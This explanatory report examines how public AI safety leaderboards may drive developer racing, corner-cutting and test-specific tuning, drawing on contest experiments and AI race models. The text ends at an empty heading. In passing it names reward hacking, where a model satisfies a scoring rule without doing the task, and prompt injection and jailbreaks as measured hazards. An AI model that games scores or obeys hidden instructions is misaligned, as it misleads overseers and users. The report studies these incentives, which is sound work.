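# How Public Safety Leaderboards Affect Racing and Test-Specific Tuning by AI Developers

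## What does a safety leaderboard show, and what can it change?

A safety leaderboard is a published list that ranks artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the companies that build them, by their results on safety evaluations. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer as "agents". Researchers have ranked such models by ability for years, using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most safety rankings date from the past two years.

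Publishers of safety leaderboards often hope to change developers' behaviour as well as to inform. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it wanted to turn security into "a race worth winning". Developers might respond by building safer systems, but they might also rush, cut back on safety work that no ranking covers, or tune their systems to the test.

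### Three kinds of ranking

A capability leaderboard ranks models by how well they do useful tasks. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LM Arena, users choose the better of two models' answers, and their votes determine the ranking.

A safety leaderboard ranks AI models by how often they behave harmfully or give way to an attacker. The newest large one is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the Pittsburgh security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Another measures reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest reward hacking rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026)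 reported large differences between models, with the worst results among open models, which anyone can download and modify.

A company scorecard grades the developer. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on their practices, policies and disclosures. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a four-point scale, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The article adds that the grades do not certify how safely any one model performs in use. Company practice and model behaviour can diverge. The reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with better benchmark results than they expected, but faulted it for having no published safety framework.

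### Choices in the display

A publisher can print scores, ranks or both, and the choice matters most when scores are very close together or very far apart. Princeton University's *Safety on GAIA*, which ranks AI agents on a set of general-assistant tasks, gives nine agents the same overall safety score, 1.00, but still numbers them from 1 to 9. A reader who saw only the ranks might think the ninth agent performed poorly. (One component of the score ranges from 1.00 down to 0.33 among the nine, so the tie depends partly on how Princeton combines the components.) On FAR.AI's list of four models, ranks alone would instead hide a gap between $58 and more than $14,000 in the estimated cost of finding a reliable attack. Ranks also don't show whether the top score is high, since a company can lead a scorecard with a C+.

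Leaderboard operators also choose how often to publish results. Chatbot Arena updates continuously, while the Future of Life Institute publishes a new edition about every six months. Live standings give developers interim feedback, which shows them their position while they can still act on it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe a compromise used by Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions. Entrants see a public ranking during the contest, but a hidden set of test items decides the final order. Because AI development has no closing date and each release starts a new round, even a report published twice a year works partly as interim feedback.

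Publishers of AI rankings normally name the companies, but they could instead send each developer its own score and its place among unnamed others. Identity disclosure, which means showing which company holds each position, lets customers and officials reward or punish particular companies. It also shows each company which rivals rank above it.

Truong and colleagues separate a benchmark's content (the questions, answer keys and marking rules) from its design (what the test should measure, and the evidence that it does). Stanford's HELM benchmark makes both public, while Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards keep their datasets private and disclose only broad task categories. When the content is public, developers can train on it, either on purpose or by collecting text from the web. Truong and colleagues cite a case from programming in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the site Codeforces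 but none of ten recent ones. They recommend keeping the content private and making the design public.

A held-out test, whose items the developer cannot train on, is hard to maintain. Evaluators usually access a commercial model through the developer's own servers, so every run of the test sends the developer the questions, which it may log. Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking the scoring, which matters most when an evaluator sells services to the companies it ranks.

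Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI laboratories and also runs the public tracker. By its own account, it funds the tracker itself, keeps editorial control and follows a published conflict-of-interest policy. A developer can learn about a weakness from either kind of result, but a public result can also bring attention and investment for first place, or embarrassment for a bad safety grade. Evidence that private feedback helps engineers therefore does not establish how public rankings affect companies.

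### Four ways to respond

Racing means speeding up development or release to get or stay ahead of rivals. A company that moves a launch up by a month because a competitor has taken first place is racing, whether or not it drops any safety work.

Corner-cutting means dropping or shortening safety work to move faster or spend less, such as cutting adversarial testing from four weeks to one. Racing makes this more tempting, but a rich developer can race without cutting corners by hiring more testers, and a poor one can skip tests to save money even with no deadline. This distinction matters when interpreting experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, participants could choose an unsafe way of developing, so that choice is a measure of corner-cutting.

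Test-specific tuning raises a model's score on one test without a matching gain in the quality the test is meant to measure. Suppose a leaderboard measures resistance to 500 known jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. A developer could improve its ranking by training a filter on the wording of those 500 prompts, but an attacker who rephrased them would still bypass the safeguards.

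Real safety improvement makes harm rarer or milder in actual use, including in situations that no test covers. In the jailbreak case, the developer would block the whole class of attack. The boundary between real improvement and tuning is blurry, since a filter trained on 500 wordings will probably stop some others too. The distinction depends on how much of the gain carries over to attacks the developer has not seen.

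A company can do all of this in the same quarter. Tuning and real improvement look identical on the leaderboard because both raise the score.

### Position as the prize

An engineer who fixes a fault has fixed it regardless of what other companies do. A place on a list depends on the others. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, describe this as a game in which each developer tries to maximise its win rate against rivals, less the cost of its investment. With a single category of ability, developer *i*'s payoff is

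$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) - c(x_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of developers, θ is a developer's ability, *x* is its investment and *c* is the cost of that investment. The function σ converts a difference in ability into a probability of winning a comparison. The two developers' probabilities in any pairing add up to one, so the win rates of all *N* developers add up to *N*/2, however good the models become. Any gain for one developer, before costs, is therefore an equal loss for the others combined.

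Under the usual logistic curve for σ, if developer A leads developer B by one unit, A wins 73% of comparisons and B wins 27%. If B invests enough to catch up, each wins half, so 23 percentage points shift from A to B. If both then improve by the same amount, the standings don't change, even though both have invested more.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) uses a harsher payoff, in which a developer gains only if its model ranks first on a leaderboard. Under that rule, a developer gains a great deal from a small lead at the top but nothing from moving from sixth to fifth.

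Developers' efforts to climb a safety leaderboard can do a lot of good even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose every developer's score rises by ten points. The ranking doesn't change, but the public is safer if the gains came from improving underlying safety rather than from tuning models to the test. The value of a safety leaderboard therefore depends on which kind of effort it encourages.

Real companies also want things that do not depend on rank, such as fewer lawsuits, and one company's absolute grade can rise without another's falling. Raman and colleagues treat the win rate as a simplification and do not assume that developers aim at any particular public leaderboard. They do find, in data from LM Arena and the model marketplace OpenRouter, that developers improve more in the categories where they trail competitors. This pattern could reflect competition for rank, but the data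 are observational, and it could also reflect diminishing returns, since progress is easier from a low base.

### How the less safe developer can come first

A simple equation separates what a leaderboard displays from what its readers want to know:

observed score = underlying safety + tuning + noise

Noise is luck in which questions the evaluator drew or how the model answered that day. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers mean safer.

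| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying safety | 80 | 74 |
| Tuning | 2 | 9 |
| Noise | −1 | +1 |
| Observed score | 81 | 84 |

B ranks first although A's system is six points safer, because B gains seven more points than A from tuning and two more from luck. Repeating the same test many times would average out the luck and make the scores more precise, but B would still lead by 83 to 82. Removing the tuning but not the luck would put A ahead by 79 to 75.

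In the example, the ranking also affects A's next decision. A needs four more points to pass B. Suppose A can gain a point with one week of tuning to the test or three weeks of work on underlying safety. It can then reach the top in four weeks by tuning or in twelve by improving its system, and a competitor's launch date may leave it only four. If a held-out test means that tuning takes six weeks a point, improving the system becomes the faster way to the top. The leaderboard has changed A's incentive even though nobody at A has changed their mind about safety.

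A single number can't fully capture a model's underlying safety. A model can resist hidden instructions well and still cheat on its tasks, and an average over several hazards depends on the weight the publisher gives each.

### Safety lists beside capability lists

Developers appear on both safety and capability leaderboards, and work that raises their rank on one can lower it on the other. Engineers who are building safeguards aren't improving the model's coding. A filter strict enough to stop most dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones, which loses votes from users. If a company spends an extra month on safety testing, it competes with its old model for that month. FAR.AI notes that the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment.

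In late 2025, the capability and safety rankings did differ. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the Center's text and vision capability rankings but came ninth on its risk index, which averages six tests. Yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best risk score and came second in both capability rankings. Princeton's nine tied agents also ranged in accuracy from 20% to 75%. So there is no fixed trade-off between capability and safety across models. However, rankings from a single point in time don't reveal what each developer gave up. A company with more money or better researchers may do well on both measures and still have to choose which one to work on next.

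A developer has reasons to care about both capability and safety rankings. Capability attracts users and investors, while a poor safety record can put off business customers and regulators. FAR.AI suggests that governments could also require a minimum safety standard for the AI they buy. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* lets a developer give a separate weight to each leaderboard it might win, and the same approach can cover safety and capability leaderboards together. A new safety ranking raises the reward for safety scores, which may draw effort away from the capability race or may just add a second race for the same staff.

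### What an ideal experiment would randomise

The cleanest test would randomly assign many similar developers to one of four conditions: no safety ranking, their own score in private, their place among unnamed rivals, or a public ranking that names every company. Researchers would separately randomize whether the test items were public or held out. They would then record release dates, hours of safety work, scores on the displayed test, scores on a test the developers had never seen, and harm in actual use. Higher scores on the displayed test without higher scores on the unseen one would indicate tuning. Earlier releases would indicate racing, and fewer hours of safety work would indicate corner-cutting.

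Nobody could run this experiment in full on today's industry, because there are too few leading developers and those in the comparison group would see their rivals' public rankings and react to them. A publisher could come closer by randomising which topics it makes public. Gray Swan, for example, could publish the standings on nine randomly chosen benchmarks of its 17 and measure the other eight in secret for a year. If developers moved staff from the hidden topics to the published ones, the comparison would overstate the benefit of publishing. It also couldn't measure any effect on racing, because a model has one release date for all topics. To study racing, the publisher would have to randomise the delay before it posts each new set of standings.

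No known study has randomised the visibility of a safety ranking among AI laboratories. Contest experiments can randomise whether a ranking is shown, but their contestants are individuals doing short tasks for small prizes. Studies of AI benchmarks observe real developers and can detect test-specific tuning, though usually without random assignment. Older industries have both ratings and long records of actual harm, but their products change far more slowly than AI models do.

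## Do visible standings make competitors work harder or give up?

Competitors who see from the standings that they are behind may work harder or give up, depending on the size of the gap. If a little more work may close it, those who thought they had finished will resume. Further effort will probably be wasted when the leader is far ahead, and economists call the resulting drop in effort the discouragement effect. A wide gap also gives the leader a reason to relax.

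Competitors who can't see the standings know only their own results and have to guess what it will take to win. Some stop too early, while others keep working long after a rival has built a lead they can't overcome. Live standings correct both mistakes, so they increase total effort only if stopping too early was the bigger problem. Studies of online competitions and laboratory contests have reached opposite conclusions about whether live standings increase effort.

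### Kaggle with and without a leaderboard

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 Kaggle contests with prizes from $1,000 to $500,000 and an average of 894 teams. Teams competed to make the most accurate predictions, for example of insurance claims. They could submit many times, and each new score appeared immediately on a public leaderboard.

Both harder work and giving up appear in the raw data. Among teams outside the top quarter, a submission was 1.4 percentage points more likely to be the team's last for each standard deviation its score fell below the best so far. Among teams in the top quarter, this gap made almost no difference. After someone clearly raised the top score, the ten teams that would finish highest submitted about 5% more often, and the other teams about 4% less often.

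All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall needed a model to estimate what would have happened without one. In the model, a team that has just finished a submission learns what the next one will cost, then either goes ahead or quits for good. It weighs that cost against the extra chance of winning, given the standings, the time left and what its rivals are likely to do. Lemus and Marshall estimated costs and abilities from the teams' actual decisions (an average submission cost a team the equivalent of about $171). They then solved the model again for contests in which teams see only their own scores. There, a team stops once its own score passes a threshold.

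In the model, a leaderboard increased submissions by about 21% and the top score by about 1.7% on average. The increase came from the stronger teams, which stayed in longer. Weaker teams seemed to quit sooner, although that estimate is imprecise. The effect varied widely, though, and the leaderboard lowered the top score in about a fifth of the contests.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions, such as that every team knows its rivals' ability, so Lemus and Marshall also ran a randomised trial. They set up 44 identical contests on Kaggle, each with five students from the University of Illinois, and gave half of the contests a live leaderboard. The students had ten days to fill in the missing values of a mathematical function, and the best entry in each contest won a $50 gift card. The contests averaged 23.6 submissions, and those without a leaderboard drew 31.6 fewer than those with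 one, which works out at about 8 submissions compared with 39. The top score was also 0.057 lower without a leaderboard, a difference equal to 30% of the average top score.

A fivefold difference is much larger than 21%, perhaps partly because of the comparison group. According to the paper, the contests without a leaderboard gave players no feedback, which suggests that students couldn't even see their own scores. People who can't tell whether their last attempt was an improvement have little reason to try again. The fivefold difference may therefore reflect the effects of seeing both one's own score and other people's. An AI company can usually get its own score by running a public test itself, so the relevant effect here is that of seeing rivals' scores.

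### When a follower should stop

Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, isolated that effect. In each of their contest's ten rounds, a player may pay to draw one random score, and the player with the highest single score at the end wins the prize. Players with private feedback see only their own scores, while players with a leaderboard also see the highest score in the contest so far.

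The choice is simplest in the last round. Suppose the leader has a score of *s* and won't draw again. The follower wins nothing without overtaking, so another draw is worth paying for only if

$$v \times (1 - F(s)) > c$$

Here *v* is the prize, *c* is the cost of a draw, and *F(s)* is the probability that a draw falls below *s*. The left side is therefore the prize multiplied by the chance of overtaking. In the laboratory the prize was $10 and a draw cost $1. Scores followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 8, so low scores were common and very high ones rare, and the chance of beating *s* was $e^{-s/8}$. The condition becomes

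$$10\,e^{-s/8} > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad s < 8 \ln 10 \approx 18.4$$

If the leader has 10, the follower has a 29% chance of overtaking, so a $1 draw is worth $2.87. If the leader has 20, the chance falls to 8% and the draw is worth 82 cents. If the prize were raised to thirty times the cost of a draw, the follower would give up when the leader had more than 27.2, rather than 18.4.

Leaders have less reason to draw than followers, because a better score doesn't help a leader who would have won anyway. With these numbers, a leader should draw in the last round only if the top score is below about 6.4. Between 6.4 and 18.4 only the follower should draw, and above 18.4 neither should.

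Players with private feedback can't make this calculation. Their best strategy is to keep drawing until their own score passes a fixed threshold, which Hudja and colleagues put at 12.16 for ten rounds. Suppose player A draws a 25 in the first round. If B can see it on a leaderboard, B should give up at once, because a draw now has only a 4% chance of winning. Without the leaderboard, B doesn't know about the 25 and keeps paying to draw until a score passes 12.16, which takes about four draws on average. B loses money, but the organizer gets more draws and some chance of a score above 25.

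A leaderboard can also keep a player drawing. Suppose A has 14 and B has 13. B would stop with private feedback, having passed the threshold. With a leaderboard, B sees A's score and pays for another draw because it has a 17% chance of taking the lead, worth $1.74.

The predicted effect of a leaderboard depends on the length of the contest. For ten rounds, Hudja and colleagues predicted 8.36 draws per contest under private feedback and 6.34 with a leaderboard. In a very long contest, the leaderboard is predicted to produce more draws than private feedback. Even with unlimited time, the stopping threshold under private feedback rises only to about 12.9, while a follower who can see the leaderboard has reason to continue until the top score passes 18.4.

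To test the ten-round prediction, the researchers recruited 96 students at Purdue University, who played in pairs. Each student played eight contests with private feedback and eight with a leaderboard, and half of the sessions started with the leaderboard contests. Pairs averaged 8.50 draws per contest with private feedback and 7.54 with a leaderboard. Winning scores were also higher with private feedback. In a second experiment, 172 other students played in groups of four for a $30 prize. These groups averaged 18.83 draws with private feedback and 14.93 with a leaderboard. This 21% drop in effort is about as large as the gain Lemus and Marshall estimated from leaderboards on Kaggle.

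The leaderboard discouraged people less than the theory predicted. In the last round of the two-player contests, when the top score was above 15, trailing players paid for a draw 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 21%.

### An early lead that changes nothing

Luck largely decides who leads in the search contest, but it plays no part in an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays its bid and only the highest bidder wins. Economists use this auction to model costly competition, such as firms spending on research to be first with a product. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) split the auction into two stages. Two players bid for a prize worth 1, learn something about each other's first bid, and then bid again. The higher total wins, and both players pay everything they have bid.

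In theory, the expected total of all bids equals the value of the prize, whatever the players learn between the stages. A bid in the first stage adds no more to a player's total than the same bid in the second, so the only reason to bid early is to influence the rival. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and A bids 0.3 in the first stage while B bids nothing. In equilibrium, each player then adds nothing with probability 0.3, and otherwise raises its total to a random amount between 0.3 and 1. A's total averages 0.545 and B's averages 0.455. If neither had bid in the first stage, each would have averaged 0.5, so A's early bid raises A's average total by 0.045 and lowers B's by the same amount.

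For the laboratory version, Goel and colleagues recruited 180 students at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus and offered a prize of 20 dirhams. Between the stages, players learned one of four things:

- the rival's exact bid
- which of the two players was ahead
- whether the rival had bid at least 5 dirhams
- whether the rival had bid at least 10 dirhams

Students bid too much under all four kinds of feedback, by an average of 7.0% to 8.7% of the prize. No two kinds differed significantly, but each average has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which could hide a modest difference. The experiment also didn't compare feedback with no feedback, since the rounds without it were only for practice. For a leaderboard publisher, the results are most relevant to the choice between showing scores and showing only ranks, and they give no sign that this choice changes total effort.

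Falling behind discouraged players within the auctions, but less than the theory predicts. Among trailing players who knew their rival's exact bid, a gap worth half the prize raised the chance of bidding nothing more by about 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in the theory. Small gaps may have encouraged these players. Their second bids were highest when the gap was about a fifth of the prize, though this estimate is imprecise.

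Sunk costs worked against discouragement by leading trailing players to bid more. If both players open with at least 5 dirhams, the first 5 from each cancel out and should not affect later bids. Yet trailing players who knew the exact bids put in about half a dirham more for every extra dirham they had already spent. In about one case in ten, a player's total bid exceeded the value of the prize. Hudja and colleagues found a similar pattern in their four-player contests, where students who overpaid to finish a project in a separate task drew more often when behind.

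### Why the results differ

| Contest | What the comparison group saw | Effort with a leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Lemus and Marshall, 57 Kaggle contests (model) | Own scores | About 21% more submissions |
| Lemus and Marshall, 44 student contests (trial) | Apparently no scores | About 39 submissions, compared with 8 |
| Hudja and colleagues, two players | Own scores | 11% fewer draws |
| Hudja and colleagues, four players | Own scores | 21% fewer draws |
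| Goel and colleagues, two bidders | Other kinds of feedback | No significant difference in total bids |

Differences in the opportunity to catch up probably explain much of the conflict. A student who fell behind in the Purdue experiment had at most nine draws left. The Kaggle contests lasted 82 days on average, and teams in the top quarter made about 40 submissions each, so a strong team that lost the lead in the first month had plenty of time to regain it.

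The cost of each submission also matters, though the direction of its effect is less obvious. In Lemus and Marshall's estimates, leaderboards raised effort more in contests where a submission was expensive relative to the prize. They attribute this to teams that stop too soon when they have no information about rivals, because they are afraid of wasting money. In the last round of the search contest, a higher cost means that a lower score by the leader is enough to make the follower give up. These findings are compatible. If submissions were free, everyone would keep submitting and the standings would change nothing. When each attempt costs more, competitors gain more from knowing where they stand, and they keep submitting if the race is close but quit if the leader is far ahead.

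Lemus and Marshall also found larger gains where the scores of the stronger teams varied more. When scores vary a lot, the lead changes often, so a team in fifth place today has less reason to expect to finish fifth. Trailing teams have more reason to quit when one competitor is reliably ahead.

### Original work and small changes

Standings can also change the kind of work people do. Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied 122 online contests in which freelance designers competed to draw a company's logo, usually for a few hundred dollars. During each contest, the client rated designs from one to five stars. Designers could see how many rival designs had each rating, but not which designs had received it.

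Gross used image-comparison software to score how similar each new logo was to the designer's best earlier work, from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical). Designers who already had a five-star logo mostly made small changes to it, and their new designs scored 0.36 higher for similarity than those of designers with low ratings or none. That difference shrank by about half when they faced a rival with a five-star logo, and several such rivals had about the same effect as one.

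Clients rated designs at unpredictable times, so some designers knew about a strong rival while others in the same position did not yet know, which supports a causal reading. Gross also checked whether designers reacted to ratings the client had not yet given, and found no sign that they did.

He argues that original work is a gamble, and that the gamble is worth more to a designer who may lose. In his model, a designer's chance of winning is the total quality of the designer's entries divided by the total quality of all entries. Suppose a designer's first logo has a quality of 1. A small change produces another logo of quality 1, while an original design has a 40% chance of quality 3 and a 60% chance of quality 1/3. Both take the same effort.

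- If rivals' entries add up to 0.5, the small change is slightly better, with an 80% chance of winning compared with 79%.
- If they add up to 10, the original design is better, at 18.5% compared with 16.7%.
- If they add up to 100, an original design raises the chance of winning only from 1.0% to 2.3%. On a $250 prize that is worth about $3, so the designer will probably stop.

Gross reports the same pattern in the contests. Designers were most likely to produce original work when they faced one rival of similar quality and had roughly even odds of winning. Heavy competition led them to stop altogether.

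For safety work, this suggests that a developer with a clear lead may just refine its existing safeguards, while a close rival may push it to try a new method. But a new method may only raise the developer's test score, and a small fix to an old safeguard can prevent real harm. Trailing competitors' willingness to take risks may also lead them to take risks with safety.

### When hiding results helps

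In all of these contests, competitors knew that a better score was possible. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) analysed contests in which nobody knows whether the goal can be reached. A rival's failure is then bad news for everyone, because it suggests that the problem has no solution.

Halac and colleagues assume a sponsor who needs only one success. If the first to succeed takes the whole prize, the sponsor should publish successes immediately, because hiding them makes contestants fear that somebody has already won. Hiding successes can help only if everyone who succeeds by the deadline shares the prize.

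A version of their two-period example with invented numbers shows why. Two contestants compete for $100. The problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and if it is, each attempt succeeds half the time. Suppose both fail in the first period.

When results are public and there is a single winner, each contestant knows that both have failed and lowers their estimate of the chance that a solution exists to 20%. A second attempt then has a 10% chance of success. A contestant who succeeds would receive $75 on average, because both might succeed at once and split the prize, so the attempt is worth $7.50.

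With hidden results and a shared prize, a contestant whose first attempt failed doesn't know whether the rival succeeded. If the rival did, a solution exists and half the prize is still available. This possibility makes a second attempt worth $10.42. If an attempt costs $9, the contestants continue under hidden sharing but quit under the public contest. With hidden results and a single winner, a second attempt would be worth $6.25, less than under either of the other two designs.

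The case for hiding results is therefore narrow, but it may apply to some safety problems. If every developer fails a new test of resistance to jailbreaks, companies that see the results might conclude that no defence exists. A publisher could instead keep early results private until a set date and then recognise every company that passed. Once one developer has a working defence, there is much less reason for secrecy, because its success proves that others can find one. The public also needs more than the one success that satisfies the sponsor in this model, since every company's system can cause harm.

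### From contests to AI laboratories

The ten-round experiment is a poor guide to companies' long-run behaviour because AI development has no closing date. But each launch is itself a deadline. A developer three weeks from release and far behind its rivals on one hazard may decide that it cannot improve its rank in time, and leave the problem for the next version.

Discouragement is a more serious problem for a safety leaderboard than for the contests in which economists have measured it. A Kaggle contest with hundreds of teams loses little when the weak ones leave, because the sponsor wants only the best entry. By Lemus and Marshall's estimates, a leaderboard suits that sponsor well because it keeps the strong teams working. Safety, however, depends on every widely used model, including the worst. If the bottom three of nine companies stop trying to improve their safety scores, they will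 probably go on selling their models, and a higher score at the top won't protect those companies' customers.

Some gaps on safety leaderboards, such as the one in attack costs on FAR.AI's list, already look large enough to discourage trailing companies. Work on safeguards accumulates, unlike random draws, and this helps a leader stay ahead. But a trailing company can copy published methods, which the players in these experiments couldn't do.

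Large budgets should make trailing companies less likely to give up. If another round of safety work costs little compared with what a company gains from a better rank, the company has reason to continue even when it is unlikely to overtake a rival. But nobody has measured what a place on a safety leaderboard is worth to an AI company. It may be worth much less than a place on a capability leaderboard, and companies may be shorter of engineers to do the work than of money.

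Companies can also benefit from finishing in a middle place. A developer that moves from eighth to fourth may gain customers or avoid the attention of regulators, whereas fourth place won nothing in the laboratory contests. These rewards give trailing companies a reason to keep working even when they have no hope of coming first. Hudja and colleagues note that their results may not hold for contests that split the prize among several contestants.

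Finally, none of these studies measured racing or corner-cutting. They counted submissions, draws and bids, and an AI company could increase its equivalent of these by fixing more faults or by retaking the same test more often. Some of the extra Kaggle submissions may have fitted the public test items better than the underlying problem. Contestants also couldn't get ahead by finishing early or skipping safety checks. Kaggle contests closed on a fixed date, and the Purdue students could draw only once a round. More effort in these contests therefore doesn't show that AI companies would develop models faster or less carefully.

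## Does falling behind in a race lead to cutting corners?

Unlike Kaggle contestants, AI developers who see the standings can respond by cutting corners. Mathematical models of technology races suggest that both the leader and the follower will do this, mostly when they are close. The experimental evidence is weaker, and no known race experiment has compared visible standings with hidden ones.

### A race in which safety costs speed

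Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is

$$\text{score} = c - s$$

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, the team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, because no other team finishes.

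A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since precautions would only slow it down. Competition gives it a reason to choose less, and µ determines how strong that reason is. If µ is 0.1, a team can overcome any rival's natural advantage by giving up a tenth of its safety. If µ is 10, capability nearly always decides the race, so a team gains little by taking risks.

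Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. For each, they looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its choice alone. They thought the first condition described AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since companies can now test their own models, a leaderboard mainly takes them from knowing their own capability to knowing everyone's.

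### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.3.

With no information, each team thinks it has an even chance of winning. Suppose both are completely safe and A considers lowering its safety by 0.01. That would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But A would win half the time anyway, and those wins would now carry a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its chance of success by half a percentage point. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams stay completely safe.

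When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(*e* + 1), which here is half its capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.65, and A wins with a 25% chance of disaster. Cutting safety starts with weak teams, because the risk a team adds matters only if it wins. A team with a capability of 0.4 has only a 20% chance of winning, so it cuts its safety to 0.2. Stronger teams then have to cut theirs to stay ahead.

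When both capabilities are public, A knows that B is 0.2 behind. If A stayed completely safe, B could win by choosing any safety level below 0.8, and it would want to because it gets nothing from A's success. A can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.2, since B would then need a safety level below zero to overtake. A wins, but at that safety level the chance of disaster is 80%.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Call the gap in capability Δ and the leader's safety level *s*. A follower that lets the leader win can expect (1 − *e*)*s*, while a follower that overtakes can have a safety level of at most *s* − Δ. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if

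$$(1-e)s \geq s - \Delta, \quad \text{or} \quad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is large enough. In this model the follower never wins, and the danger comes from the leader lowering its safety level to stay in front.

Public information makes the race much safer if B is far behind. With a capability of 0.3, B trails by 1.2, so A can choose complete safety and still win. If A knew only its own capability, it would still choose a safety level of 0.75.

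| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if A has 1.5 and B has 1.3 | If A has 1.5 and B has 0.3 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 80% | 0% | 42% |

Average risk is higher under public information here because close races are common and very dangerous. Other settings can reverse this. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when everything is public. Even a team with the maximum capability would choose a safety level of only 0.67 if it doesn't know its rival's capability, whereas a team that knows it leads by at least 0.5 would choose complete safety.

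The number of teams can affect the risk more than what the teams know. With five teams and the first example's settings, the formulas give a risk of 60% with no information and about 67% in the other two conditions. Several companies build leading AI models, so the two-team example may overstate how much a publisher could reduce the risk by keeping capability rankings private.

### When luck also decides the winner

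In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They studied two states competing for a dangerous military technology, with the same choice between safety and speed. If the states' scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

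$$P = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

(In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. Suppose two equal competitors are completely safe and one gives up 0.1 of its safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if *m* is 1, to 65% if *m* is 6, and to 88% if *m* is 20.

How much safety survives in a close race can be worked out directly when both sides know they are equally capable. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *mx*/4. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, where *e* is enmity again. The cut also adds a risk of *x* in the half of cases that the competitor would have won anyway. The gain equals the cost when

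$$\frac{m\,e\,s}{4} = \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad s = \frac{2}{em}$$

With an enmity of 1, both competitors are completely safe if *m* is 2 or less. They choose a safety level of 0.5 if *m* is 4 and 0.1 if *m* is 20. Two rivals who know they are evenly matched may therefore be very careful or very reckless, depending on how much speed they gain by cutting safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the risk is never higher when states know nothing about capabilities than when each state knows only its own. Compared with this private information, making every state's capability public can raise or lower the risk, depending on *m*. In the case they plotted, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. As *m* approaches zero, no state takes risks in either condition.

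The reason is that close rivals who can see each other's capabilities react strongly to a change in decisiveness. When decisiveness (*m*) is high, they give up almost all their safety, and they restore it quickly once luck matters more and cutting safety helps less. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because most of them expect to be well ahead or well behind.

The threshold of 6 applies only to those settings, and crossing it doesn't always do much harm. If the higher score always wins the race, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues apply again. With the same enmity and maximum capability, they give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is private or public, so publicity adds almost nothing, compared with eight percentage points in the earlier example.

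Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a new technology is a version of an existing one, because developers then know how their efforts will translate into results. Much of AI development is like this. A company that drops a month of testing can be fairly sure of launching about a month earlier. However, a launch doesn't end the race, and losing one round harms a company much less than losing a race for a decisive weapon would. In the model, this is equivalent to lower enmity, which gives the company less reason to cut corners.

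Two other differences make the models too optimistic about AI. Both models assume that a disaster hurts the developer as much as anyone, but a company may bear only a small part of the harm its product does. AI companies that lose a race also keep selling their models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, the race became more dangerous the more those precautions mattered. Each developer's precautions slow only that developer but benefit both, so each takes too few.

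### Rivals who only think they are behind

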